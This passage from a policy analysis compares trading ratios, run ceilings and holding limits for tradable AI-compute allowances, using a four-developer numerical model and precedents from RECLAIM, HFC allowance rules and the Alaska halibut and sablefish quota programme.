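Suppose there is no run ceiling, but Developer 1 needs $\rho$ allowances for each unit it uses beyond its grant of 12.5. The other three trade one for one. (The risk-weighted permits in Christoph's proposal apply the multiplier to the whole run, including the part that the grant covers.) Developer 1 expands until one more unit is worth $\rho$ times the allowance price:

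$$\frac{6}{2\sqrt{x_1}} = \rho p.$$

The price then adjusts until everyone's use, plus what the regulator cancels, comes to 50:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + (\rho - 1)(x_1 - 12.5) = 50.$$

At a trading ratio of 1.5, the allowance price is 0.41 and Developer 1 pays 0.62 for each extra unit. Its run shrinks from 36 units to 23.7. It buys 16.8 allowances to use 11.2 more units, and the regulator cancels the other 5.6. Total value is 46.2, so half the gains from trade remain.

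| Rule | Developer 1's run | Developer 2's run | Units cancelled | Gains from trade that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 36 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Ratio of 1.05, as for HFCs | 34.2 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 93% |
| Ratio of 1.5 | 23.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 50% |
| Ratio of 2.19 | 16 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Ceiling of 16 for everyone | 16 | 16 | 0 | 40% |

A ratio of about 2.19 reduces Developer 1's run to 16 units, as the ceiling does, but it preserves less of the gains because the regulator cancels 4.2 units. A ratio that applies to only one company can also shift the largest run to another company. Here, the lower allowance price lets Developer 2, which still buys allowances one for one, expand its run to 19.2 units, so the largest run in the market still exceeds 16 units.

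Sellers would prefer the ratio. They receive 7.2 at a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.35 under the ceiling, because Developer 1 keeps buying and needs more allowances for each unit it uses. States that joined an agreement to sell allowances would therefore have a reason to support a ratio over a ceiling, regardless of which was safer.

A trading ratio has to apply to each buyer separately, because the market as a whole can easily satisfy it without restraining one expanding plant. RECLAIM had to meet a federal requirement that reductions exceed new emissions by 1.2 to 1, but it could count them across the whole programme. In 2003 its ratio for nitrogen oxides was 775 to 1, according to Luong and colleagues.

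### If the developer's value of compute doubles

The regulator chose a ratio of 2.19 because it knew that Developer 1's value, $v$, was 6. If a new product then doubled $v$ to 12, Developer 1's run would grow from 16 units to 24.4 under the same ratio. The regulator would need a ratio of about 3.9 to bring it back to 16. A fixed ceiling would keep the run at 16 units without anyone having to estimate what the run is worth.

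Martin Weitzman analysed this kind of choice in *Prices vs. quantities* (1974). A regulator who sets a price doesn't know how much the company will use, while one who sets a quantity doesn't know what the limit will cost the company. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the harm from each additional unit rises compared with how quickly the company's benefit from it falls.

To apply this to a training run, let $c$ be the amount by which the value of one more unit falls as the run grows by a unit, and $d$ the amount by which the expected harm from one more unit rises. The regulator is uncertain about the general level of the developer's value, with variance $\sigma^2$. If these slopes are constant, the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

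$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (c - d)}{2c^2}.$$

A price does better than a ceiling when $c$ is larger than $d$, and worse when $c$ is smaller. If each unit does the same harm as the last, $d$ is zero and the price always does better. If danger rises sharply around some size of run, $d$ is large there and a modest overshoot could do great harm, so the ceiling does better.

For Developer 1 at 16 units, $c$ is about 0.023, while one more unit is worth 0.75 to it. The value of extra compute therefore falls by only about 3 percent with each unit added, so danger would not have to rise very steeply to favour a ceiling. The formula is reliable only for small changes, because the square-root curve is not straight, and a doubling of value is a large shock. The main obstacle is that nobody has measured $d$, so the case for a ceiling rests on a belief about how danger grows with the size of a run, and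 the evidence for that belief is weak.

A trading ratio multiplies an allowance price that also moves, so it is not quite a price in Weitzman's sense. When Developer 1's value doubles, its extra demand raises what it pays per unit from 0.75 to 1.21. If a tax had instead kept the cost at 0.75, Developer 1 would want 64 units, more than the whole cap. The aggregate cap therefore makes the ratio safer than a tax, but it still allows a run well above 16 units.

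Under the ceiling, the developer bears the uncertainty. When the developer's value doubles, its shadow price rises from 0.49 to 1.24, so it would gain about two and a half times as much from each unit it hid from inspectors. It would also have more reason to lobby for a higher ceiling.

Similarly, during California's electricity crisis, RECLAIM's regulator, South Coast AQMD, changed the rules in May 2001 to stabilise credit prices by both reducing demand and adding supply, according to Luong and colleagues. Power plants generally could not use nitrogen credits bought after 11 January 2001 to cover their emissions. This restriction lasted until January 2005, and the regulator set up other ways for plants to obtain reductions, including a mitigation fee.

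By 2004 credits were selling for under a dollar a pound near the end of each compliance period. A compute regulator that promises a fixed quantity may likewise change the rules when the limit becomes expensive enough, so the agreement should specify in advance who can change them and how long the changes can last.

### Deciding who is a large holder

If large holders face a higher ratio, the rules must define "large". A share of the cap would work better than a fixed number of allowances, as with a holding limit. The measure has to cover the whole period, or a developer could sell allowances the day before the count and buy them back the day after. Use is probably a better basis than ownership, because a developer that rents chips might let the data centre's owner hold the allowances.

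A more serious problem is that a small company could buy allowances at one for one and use them on behalf of a large company. At a ratio of 2.19, Developer 1 pays 0.41 more per unit than a small buyer, and the two companies could split the difference. If this worked for all its purchases, Developer 1 would return to 36 units.

HFC law has usable definitions of related companies, although it uses them to relax the rules. Under the current regulations, eCFR's *Production and Consumption Controls*, a company can use allowances held by a company it majority-owns, or by one under common ownership, without a formal transfer or a deduction. Majority ownership means a stake of at least 50 percent. Common ownership means that one person owns at least 30 percent of both companies, or that close relatives own a majority of each.

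This makes sense when the deduction is a small charge on trade between separate companies. A ratio meant to prevent concentration needs the opposite rule, with the holdings of related companies added together and the higher ratio applied to the total. The 50 percent test would also be too narrow for AI. A cloud company that owned 49 percent of a developer, supplied all its chips under contract and had a right to use its models could control most of what mattered and still count as unrelated.

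The agency was stricter about newcomers. It reserved a pool of free allowances, less than 3 percent of the total for 2022, partly for companies new to importing HFCs. It excluded subsidiaries and companies with any common ownership or family ties to an existing holder. When a commenter warned that existing holders might buy back companies they had recently separated from, EPA excluded recent affiliates too.

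Each newcomer could receive only a limited number of allowances and could not transfer them, so nobody could join just to sell them. A compute regulator could use the same rule for small developers, but the rule would also have to cover rented computing. Otherwise a newcomer could keep its allowances and use them to train a model for somebody else.

Sellers of HFC allowances also have to report the price of every transfer. The same rule would help with compute allowances, because a company that regularly sold them to a supposedly unrelated buyer for almost nothing would be worth investigating.

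### Ratios that rise in steps

A schedule that applies to every developer would not have to name the largest one. Suppose any developer can trade one for one until it uses 16 units, and then needs two allowances for each additional unit. Developer 1's run is then 19.6 units, Developer 2's is 16, and 46 percent of the gains from trade remain. Compared with a flat ratio of 1.5, this schedule preserves nearly as much of the gains and makes the largest run 4.1 units smaller.

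The higher ratio should apply only to units above the threshold, just as a higher income tax rate applies only to income above its threshold. If passing 16 units doubled the ratio on all purchases, Developer 1 would need 3.5 extra allowances to reach 16 units but 9 to reach 17. Developers would cluster just below the threshold and argue over every unit near it.

A steep enough step reproduces the ceiling. Developer 1 stops at 16 if the ratio above that point is at least

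$$1 + \frac{\mu_1}{p} = 1 + \frac{0.49}{0.26} \approx 2.85,$$

where $\mu_1$ is its shadow price under the ceiling. Nobody buys at the higher ratio, so the regulator cancels nothing and the runs are the same as under the ceiling. But if Developer 1's value doubles, its run grows to 21.9 units, and the regulator would need a ratio of about 5.7 to stop it at 16. However steep the schedule, some level of demand will overcome it unless the last step forbids further use.

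These figures assume one run per developer. When a developer has several projects, a schedule based on its total use, like a holding limit, does not restrict any single run. A schedule based on the size of each run would, but inspectors would then need the same training histories as they would for a ceiling.

### Whether to reissue cancelled allowances

Most of the loss at a ratio of 1.5 comes from cancelled allowances, not from compute going to developers who value it less. If the regulator gave the other three developers enough extra allowances to bring total use back to 50 units, 88 percent of the gains from trade would remain, instead of 50 percent. The regulator would have to issue about 7.1 units, more than the 5.6 originally cancelled, because the lower price would lead Developer 1 to buy more, increasing its run from 23.7 to 26.7 units.

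Whether to reissue the deducted allowances depends on the purpose of the trading ratio. Reissuing HFC allowances would defeat the purpose of the deduction, since Congress wanted transfers to reduce the total. A compute regulator that was satisfied with its cap and wanted only to spread out the allowances would have little reason to reduce total use. If it also wanted less compute used overall, it could lower the cap directly, which would be more predictable than a reduction that depended on how much Developer 1 bought.

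If the regulator gave the reissued allowances to sellers in proportion to their sales, a seller would give up 1.5 allowances and get 0.5 back. The seller could then accept a lower price from Developer 1, and the ratio would have almost no effect. If the regulator divided them in proportion to compute use, Developer 1 would get more than half. An equal grant to every small developer, fixed before trading starts, would avoid both problems.

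Reissue matters even more when the regulator uses a ratio alongside a ceiling. Suppose Developer 1 has a second project worth half as much as its first, and no run may exceed 16 units. With the ceiling alone, Developer 1 uses 59 percent of all compute and 75 percent of the gains from trade remain. Adding a ratio of 1.5 on its purchases lowers its share to 50 percent, but only 48 percent of the gains remain. If the regulator reissues the cancelled allowances to the other developers, Developer 1's share falls to 48 percent and 71 percent of the gains remain. The ratio with reissue gives the same result as a holding limit at 48 percent of the cap, as long as the regulator has correctly guessed what compute is worth to Developer 1.

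## Alaska halibut and sablefish: tradable quota with limits on holders and vessels

The halibut and sablefish fishery off Alaska has combined tradable quota with limits on owners and boats since 1995. Economists have estimated what its restrictions cost, whereas the cost of a holding limit or a trading ratio in the four-developer market depended on invented numbers.

Before 1995, managers limited the total catch and let boats race for it. The race led to too much fishing capacity, lower-quality fish and more conflict between fishers, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Halibut/Sablefish IFQ Program*. The council, which helps manage fishing in federal waters off Alaska, recommended individual quotas in 1991. Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management* explains that one worry was that larger operators would buy out smaller ones. The programme therefore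 restricts who may buy quota and which boats may use it.

### Shares of a total that changes every year

Holders own "quota shares", which last from year to year. Each year managers set a catch limit for each area and divide it among the holders. If a holder has $q$ of the $Q$ share units in an area and the catch limit is $T$ pounds, it may catch

$$\frac{q}{Q} \times T.$$

In 2025 the halibut limit for Southeast Alaska was 3.07 million pounds, so a holder with 1 percent of the shares could catch 30,700 pounds. If managers cut the limit by a fifth, the same holder could catch 24,560 pounds.

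A compute agreement could use the same two layers, with lasting shares of the aggregate cap and allowances that regulators recalculate each year. Tightening the cap would then cut everyone's allowances by the same percentage, and nobody would have to renegotiate the division. But developers who had paid for shares would have a strong reason to oppose any cut.

### Limits on holders, vessels and classes

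The percentages below come from NOAA Fisheries' *Quota Share Use Caps And Vessel IFQ Caps* (2025) and the current regulations in the eCFR, *Limitations on use of QS and IFQ*.

| Rule | Halibut | Sablefish | Closest compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that one holder may use | 0.5% across Southeast Alaska and the Gulf, 1% within Southeast, 1.5% in the Bering Sea and Aleutians | 1% overall, 1% within Southeast | Holding limit |
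| One vessel's catch in a year | 0.5% overall, 1% within Southeast | 1% overall, 1% within Southeast | Limit on one data centre |
| Vessel classes | Holders must generally use shares on boats of the matching class | Same | Allowances reserved for smaller developers |
| Blocks that one holder may own in an area | 3 | 2 | Limit on small, indivisible bundles of allowances |

The holder limits are fixed numbers of share units based on the 1996 totals, while the vessel limits rise and fall with the year's catch. In 2025 one boat could land 70,250 pounds of halibut under the overall limit, or 610,299 pounds of sablefish.

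A block is a group of shares that can only be sold whole. Limiting the number of blocks per holder keeps large operators from accumulating small parcels and leaves some for other buyers. A holder who also owns unblocked shares in an area may have only one block there. Regulators raised the halibut limit to three blocks in a 2007 rule, available on GovInfo.

None of these rules works quite like a ceiling on one training run. The vessel limit applies to everything a boat lands in a year, while a run ceiling applies to each run separately, so a developer can carry out as many runs as its allowances cover. A similar annual limit on each data centre wouldn't cap the size of a run either, because a developer can spread one run across several sites. Suppose the aggregate cap is $10^{28}$ FLOP a year and no data centre may use more than 0.5 percent of it, or $5 \times 10^{25}$. A site with 100,000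 H100s would reach that limit in about six days, at the speed MIRI assumes. But a developer could still train a model with $10^{27}$ FLOP by dividing the work among twenty sites.

The vessel limit also has an exception for large holders. Someone whose own quota exceeds the limit may catch the full quota with one boat, but holders may not combine their quotas on one boat to exceed the limit. A run ceiling with the same exception would stop small developers from pooling their allowances to exceed the ceiling, but would let the largest developer exceed it with its own allowances.

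A percentage of the cap is also a poor way to set a run ceiling. In the four-developer market, keeping the ceiling at a constant share of the cap preserved the gains from trade as the cap grew, but it would also have allowed larger runs each year. A boat can land twice as much halibut when the total catch doubles without doing obvious extra harm, but doubling the size of a training run might make it more harmful.

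Vessel classes come closer to a restriction on size, because they stop owners of large boats from buying all the quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone off Alaska; Allowing Quota Shares* (1996) loosened the classes by letting holders use shares on smaller boats than their class required. This resembled RECLAIM's one-way trading between zones, since quota could move to smaller boats but not larger ones. Current rules also allow some movement the other way. In three areas, holders can use class D halibut shares, meant for the smallest boats, on boats up to 60 feet long.

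### Consolidation below the limits

No boat may land more than 0.5 percent of the halibut, so at least 200 boats are needed to land the full catch. The 1 percent limit for sablefish requires at least 100. These minimums were far below the number of boats that fished for halibut. According to Hartley and Fina's *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas*, the halibut fisheries had more participants when quotas began than any other fishery with individual quotas.

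Roughly 3,400 vessels landed halibut in 1994, about 2,000 in 1995 and about 1,000 two decades later. Over those two decades, the number of halibut quota holders fell from about 4,800 to roughly half that. The limits ruled out a fleet of a few dozen boats but still allowed a great deal of consolidation. Some of this was intended, because the old race had encouraged too much fishing capacity. Nobody can observe how far consolidation would have gone without the limits.

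*The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* (2019), a twenty-year retrospective, concludes that the programme created winners and losers, including between generations. The first generation received its shares for past fishing, while most later entrants had to buy theirs. Holding limits do little to help later entrants, since a fishery can have hundreds of owners and still be very expensive to join.

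A limit is also much easier to impose when nearly everyone already meets it. If each developer could hold at most half a percent of the world's AI compute, it would take at least 200 developers to hold all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together already account for about a fifth of the total, so regulators would have to break up both companies' holdings or set the limit many times higher.

Alaska avoided most of this conflict by letting people keep shares above the limit if they had received them in the initial allocation. If a compute agreement did the same, it would exempt the developers that the limit was meant to restrain. The exemption might still be useful if it covered a fixed amount of compute and the cap was growing. A developer that started with 15 percent of the cap and could not buy more would have 7.5 percent once the cap doubled. An exempt holder's percentage in Alaska does not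 shrink this way, because its shares entitle it to a fixed percentage of the total.

Regulators have also suspended the vessel limits for halibut in most of the Bering Sea and Aleutian areas from 2023 to 2027. Boats there still landed only 67 percent of the 2025 allocation in Area 4A and 29 percent in Areas 4C and 4D, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Allocations and Landings* (2025). The vessel limit was evidently not the only obstacle to using the quota, though the catch might have been even smaller had the limit applied.

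### What the trading restrictions cost

*Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew, 2015) is one of the few studies to measure what such restrictions cost. It estimates that they reduced the fishery's resource rent, roughly the value of the catch minus the cost of catching it, by 25 percent for halibut and 9 percent for sablefish.

The programme has both restricted and unrestricted permits, so the researchers could compare the two within the same fishery, using detailed data that NOAA, the federal agency that runs the programme, had collected since it began. This is better than comparing two fisheries, which might differ in their fish, weather and buyers. But the price of unrestricted permits partly depends on the restrictions on all the others, so an estimate based on this comparison has to allow for what would happen if every restriction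 were removed.

In the four-developer market, suppose half of the 50 allowances are reserved for the three smaller developers and anyone may use the rest. Developer 1 buys all 25 unrestricted allowances at 0.60 each, and the others buy the 25 restricted ones at 0.37. Restricted allowances are therefore 38 percent cheaper, but this gap greatly overstates the loss in total value. If the regulator removed the restriction, all the allowances would trade at 0.50, and total value would rise from 48.7 to 50, an increase of less than 3 percent.

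The estimates also seem sensitive to data or method. In a talk on the same research, apparently based on an earlier version, Kroetz put the reductions at 32 percent for halibut and 22 percent for sablefish. The final sablefish figure is less than half the one in the talk. The estimated loss was larger for halibut in both versions, so that ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

An accurate estimate of lost rent would still not give the share of the gains from trade that the restrictions eliminated. In the four-developer market with one run each, a ceiling of 16 reduced total value by 9 percent compared with free trade. That loss was about 60 percent of the gains from trade, because most of the total value existed before anyone traded. A 9 percent loss in the sablefish fishery could be a small or large share of the gains from trade there.

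Trading seems to have benefits in fisheries. Ho found that trading reduced fishers' production costs after Norway made its non-tradable fishing permits tradable in the 2000s. But people want more from a fishery than low costs. Aspelund (2025) points out that restricting trade can increase employment and keep earnings from becoming concentrated, which matters when workers cannot easily find equally good jobs elsewhere.

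Kroetz and Sanchirico, writing about limits on quota accumulation in a trawl fishery, likewise caution that a full evaluation would have to value the social benefits. A compute regulator would find this even harder. The main benefit of a holding limit might be preventing any one company from gaining too much power, and nobody has a good way to put a price on that. A cost of 25 percent could be worthwhile or wasteful, depending on how likely a company would be to gain that much power without the limit.

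The estimates are also at least a decade old, and conditions in the fishery have changed. Boats landed only 63 percent of the sablefish allocation in 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries. A limit on buying more quota may cost little when quota is plentiful, but it could cost a lot if the unused quota belongs to people without suitable boats and the limit keeps it from those who could catch the fish.

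### Owners, skippers and linked companies

Limits on holders are easy to evade if one person can own quota on paper while another controls it. The programme's designers wanted the people who fish to hold most of the shares, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska; Revisions to IFQ Program*. An individual who holds shares in class B, C or D, the classes for ordinary catching boats, must therefore usually be on board when the crew catches the fish.

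The main exception lets people who received shares in the initial allocation hire a skipper if they own at least 20 percent of the boat. Individuals in Southeast Alaska do not have this option. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) let initial recipients meet the ownership test through companies and other collective ties. Under the current formula, someone who owns half of a company that owns 40 percent of a boat has a 20 percent interest, the minimum required.

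NOAA Fisheries' *Regulatory Impact Review and Initial Regulatory Flexibility Analysis for Seven Proposed Amendments* (2005) favoured tightening the criteria for hired skippers. The rules now require an individual to have owned the 20 percent stake for the previous twelve months, which makes it harder to buy a nominal stake in a boat just before the season. Original recipients also cannot hire skippers to fish shares they acquired after 12 February 2010, with a narrow exception for small blocks that holders had combined. They can still hire skippers to fish their older shares, but they cannot keep expanding a business they run from shore.

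A similar rule for compute would require the company that holds an allowance to control the model it trains, so that small developers could not act as fronts for a large one. To enforce it, the regulator would need to see the contracts and find out who received the model weights.

The Alaskan limit on holders covers shares that a person uses "individually or collectively", so a person should not get a second limit by putting some of them in a company's name. Compute regulators would have to decide how much of a company's holding to attribute to each investor. Suppose an investor owns 40 percent of each of three developers, and each developer has 15 percent of all allowances. If regulators count allowances in proportion to ownership, the investor holds 18 percent, which is within a 20 percent limit. But if the investor controls all three developers, they control 45 percent of allowances.

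Alaska also requires companies that hold quota shares, except publicly held ones, to name their owners every year, down to individual people. A company that received class B, C or D shares in the initial allocation generally loses its right to use a hired skipper if it adds even one shareholder. It must then transfer the quota shares to an individual before anyone can use them. AI developers raise money from new investors so often that this rule would soon end most of their exemptions. The rule does not apply to publicly held companies, so copying it exactly would give developers a reason to go public.

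Temporary transfers can also become a form of leasing. Someone too ill to fish can transfer a year's quota to another person, but generally not if they have done so in three of the previous seven years. The application must give the price, the buyer's main source of financing and the buyer's relationship to the seller. Asking about financing would be especially useful for compute allowances, because a small developer that borrowed from a large one to buy them might not be independent of it.

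The rules do allow planned leasing by community organisations, which buy quota for small coastal communities. Together, these organisations may hold up to 21 percent of the shares in each of the main Gulf areas, where they can lease the annual quota only to local residents. A resident who leases this quota generally cannot hold more than 50,000 pounds of quota for that species from all sources. A compute agreement could give universities or smaller countries a similar role, with a limit on how much each user could lease so that one company could not take the whole pool.

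Vessel owners and operators share liability with quota holders when a boat exceeds its limit. Making cloud companies liable in the same way would give them a reason to check their customers' allowances and the size of each training run.

Regulators are still deciding who counts as a genuine holder. The council's *October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the council asked staff to study a minimum age of 12, 16 or 18 for receiving quota. Without a minimum age, a family near its limit could try to put shares in its children's names.

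### When one holder can move the price

Holding limits can help keep a quota market efficient as well as benefit small holders. Robert Hahn argued in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) that a permit market can become inefficient when one company is large enough to influence the price.

Suppose Developer 1 knows that its own choices affect the allowance price $p$, while the other three developers take the price as given. If $V_1$ is the value of its run, $x_1$ its compute and $F_1$ its initial grant, it chooses $x_1$ so that

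$$V_1'(x_1) = p + (x_1 - F_1)\frac{dp}{dx_1}.$$

The last term is how much one more unit changes what Developer 1 pays for all the allowances it buys, or earns from all those it sells. It is zero only when $x_1 = F_1$, meaning that Developer 1 neither buys nor sells. In Hahn's model, the market is therefore fully efficient only if the dominant company's initial grant equals what it would use under perfect competition. The initial division of allowances now affects efficiency, which it did not do when everyone took the price as given.

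| Developer 1's initial grant | Developer 1's run | Allowance price | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 28.7 | 0.41 | 49.4 |
| 36 | 36 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 50 | 45.6 | 0.89 | 48.4 |

With a grant of 12.5 allowances, Developer 1 buys fewer than it would under perfect competition, to keep the price down. With all 50, it withholds some from sale to keep the price up, and the other three developers get only 4.4 units between them instead of 14. A generous initial grant would therefore make the largest run larger.

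A holding limit could help in the last case. If Developer 1 could hold at most 36 allowances, or 72 percent of the cap, it would have to sell the other 14. The price would fall to 0.50 and total value would return to 50. A tighter limit would prevent some efficient use, and a limit below about 47 percent of the cap would reduce total value by more than the withholding it prevented. In the first case, where Developer 1 already buys too little, a holding limit below 28.7 units would only make the market less efficient.

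Developers might also withhold allowances to weaken competitors, which this model leaves out. A developer might accept a loss on unused allowances if the shortage stopped a rival from releasing a better AI model. That would justify a lower limit than the calculation suggests, although probably nothing close to Alaska's half a percent. Halibut quota has hundreds of owners, none of whom could gain much by withholding it, so Alaska's limit is strict more to protect small operators than to prevent withholding.

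A compute regulator would also struggle to tell from the number of unused allowances whether holders were withholding them. More than a third of the sablefish quota went uncaught in 2025, even though the general limit was 1 percent of the shares per holder. The regulator would need to know whether the owner of unused allowances had refused reasonable offers or nobody had wanted to buy.
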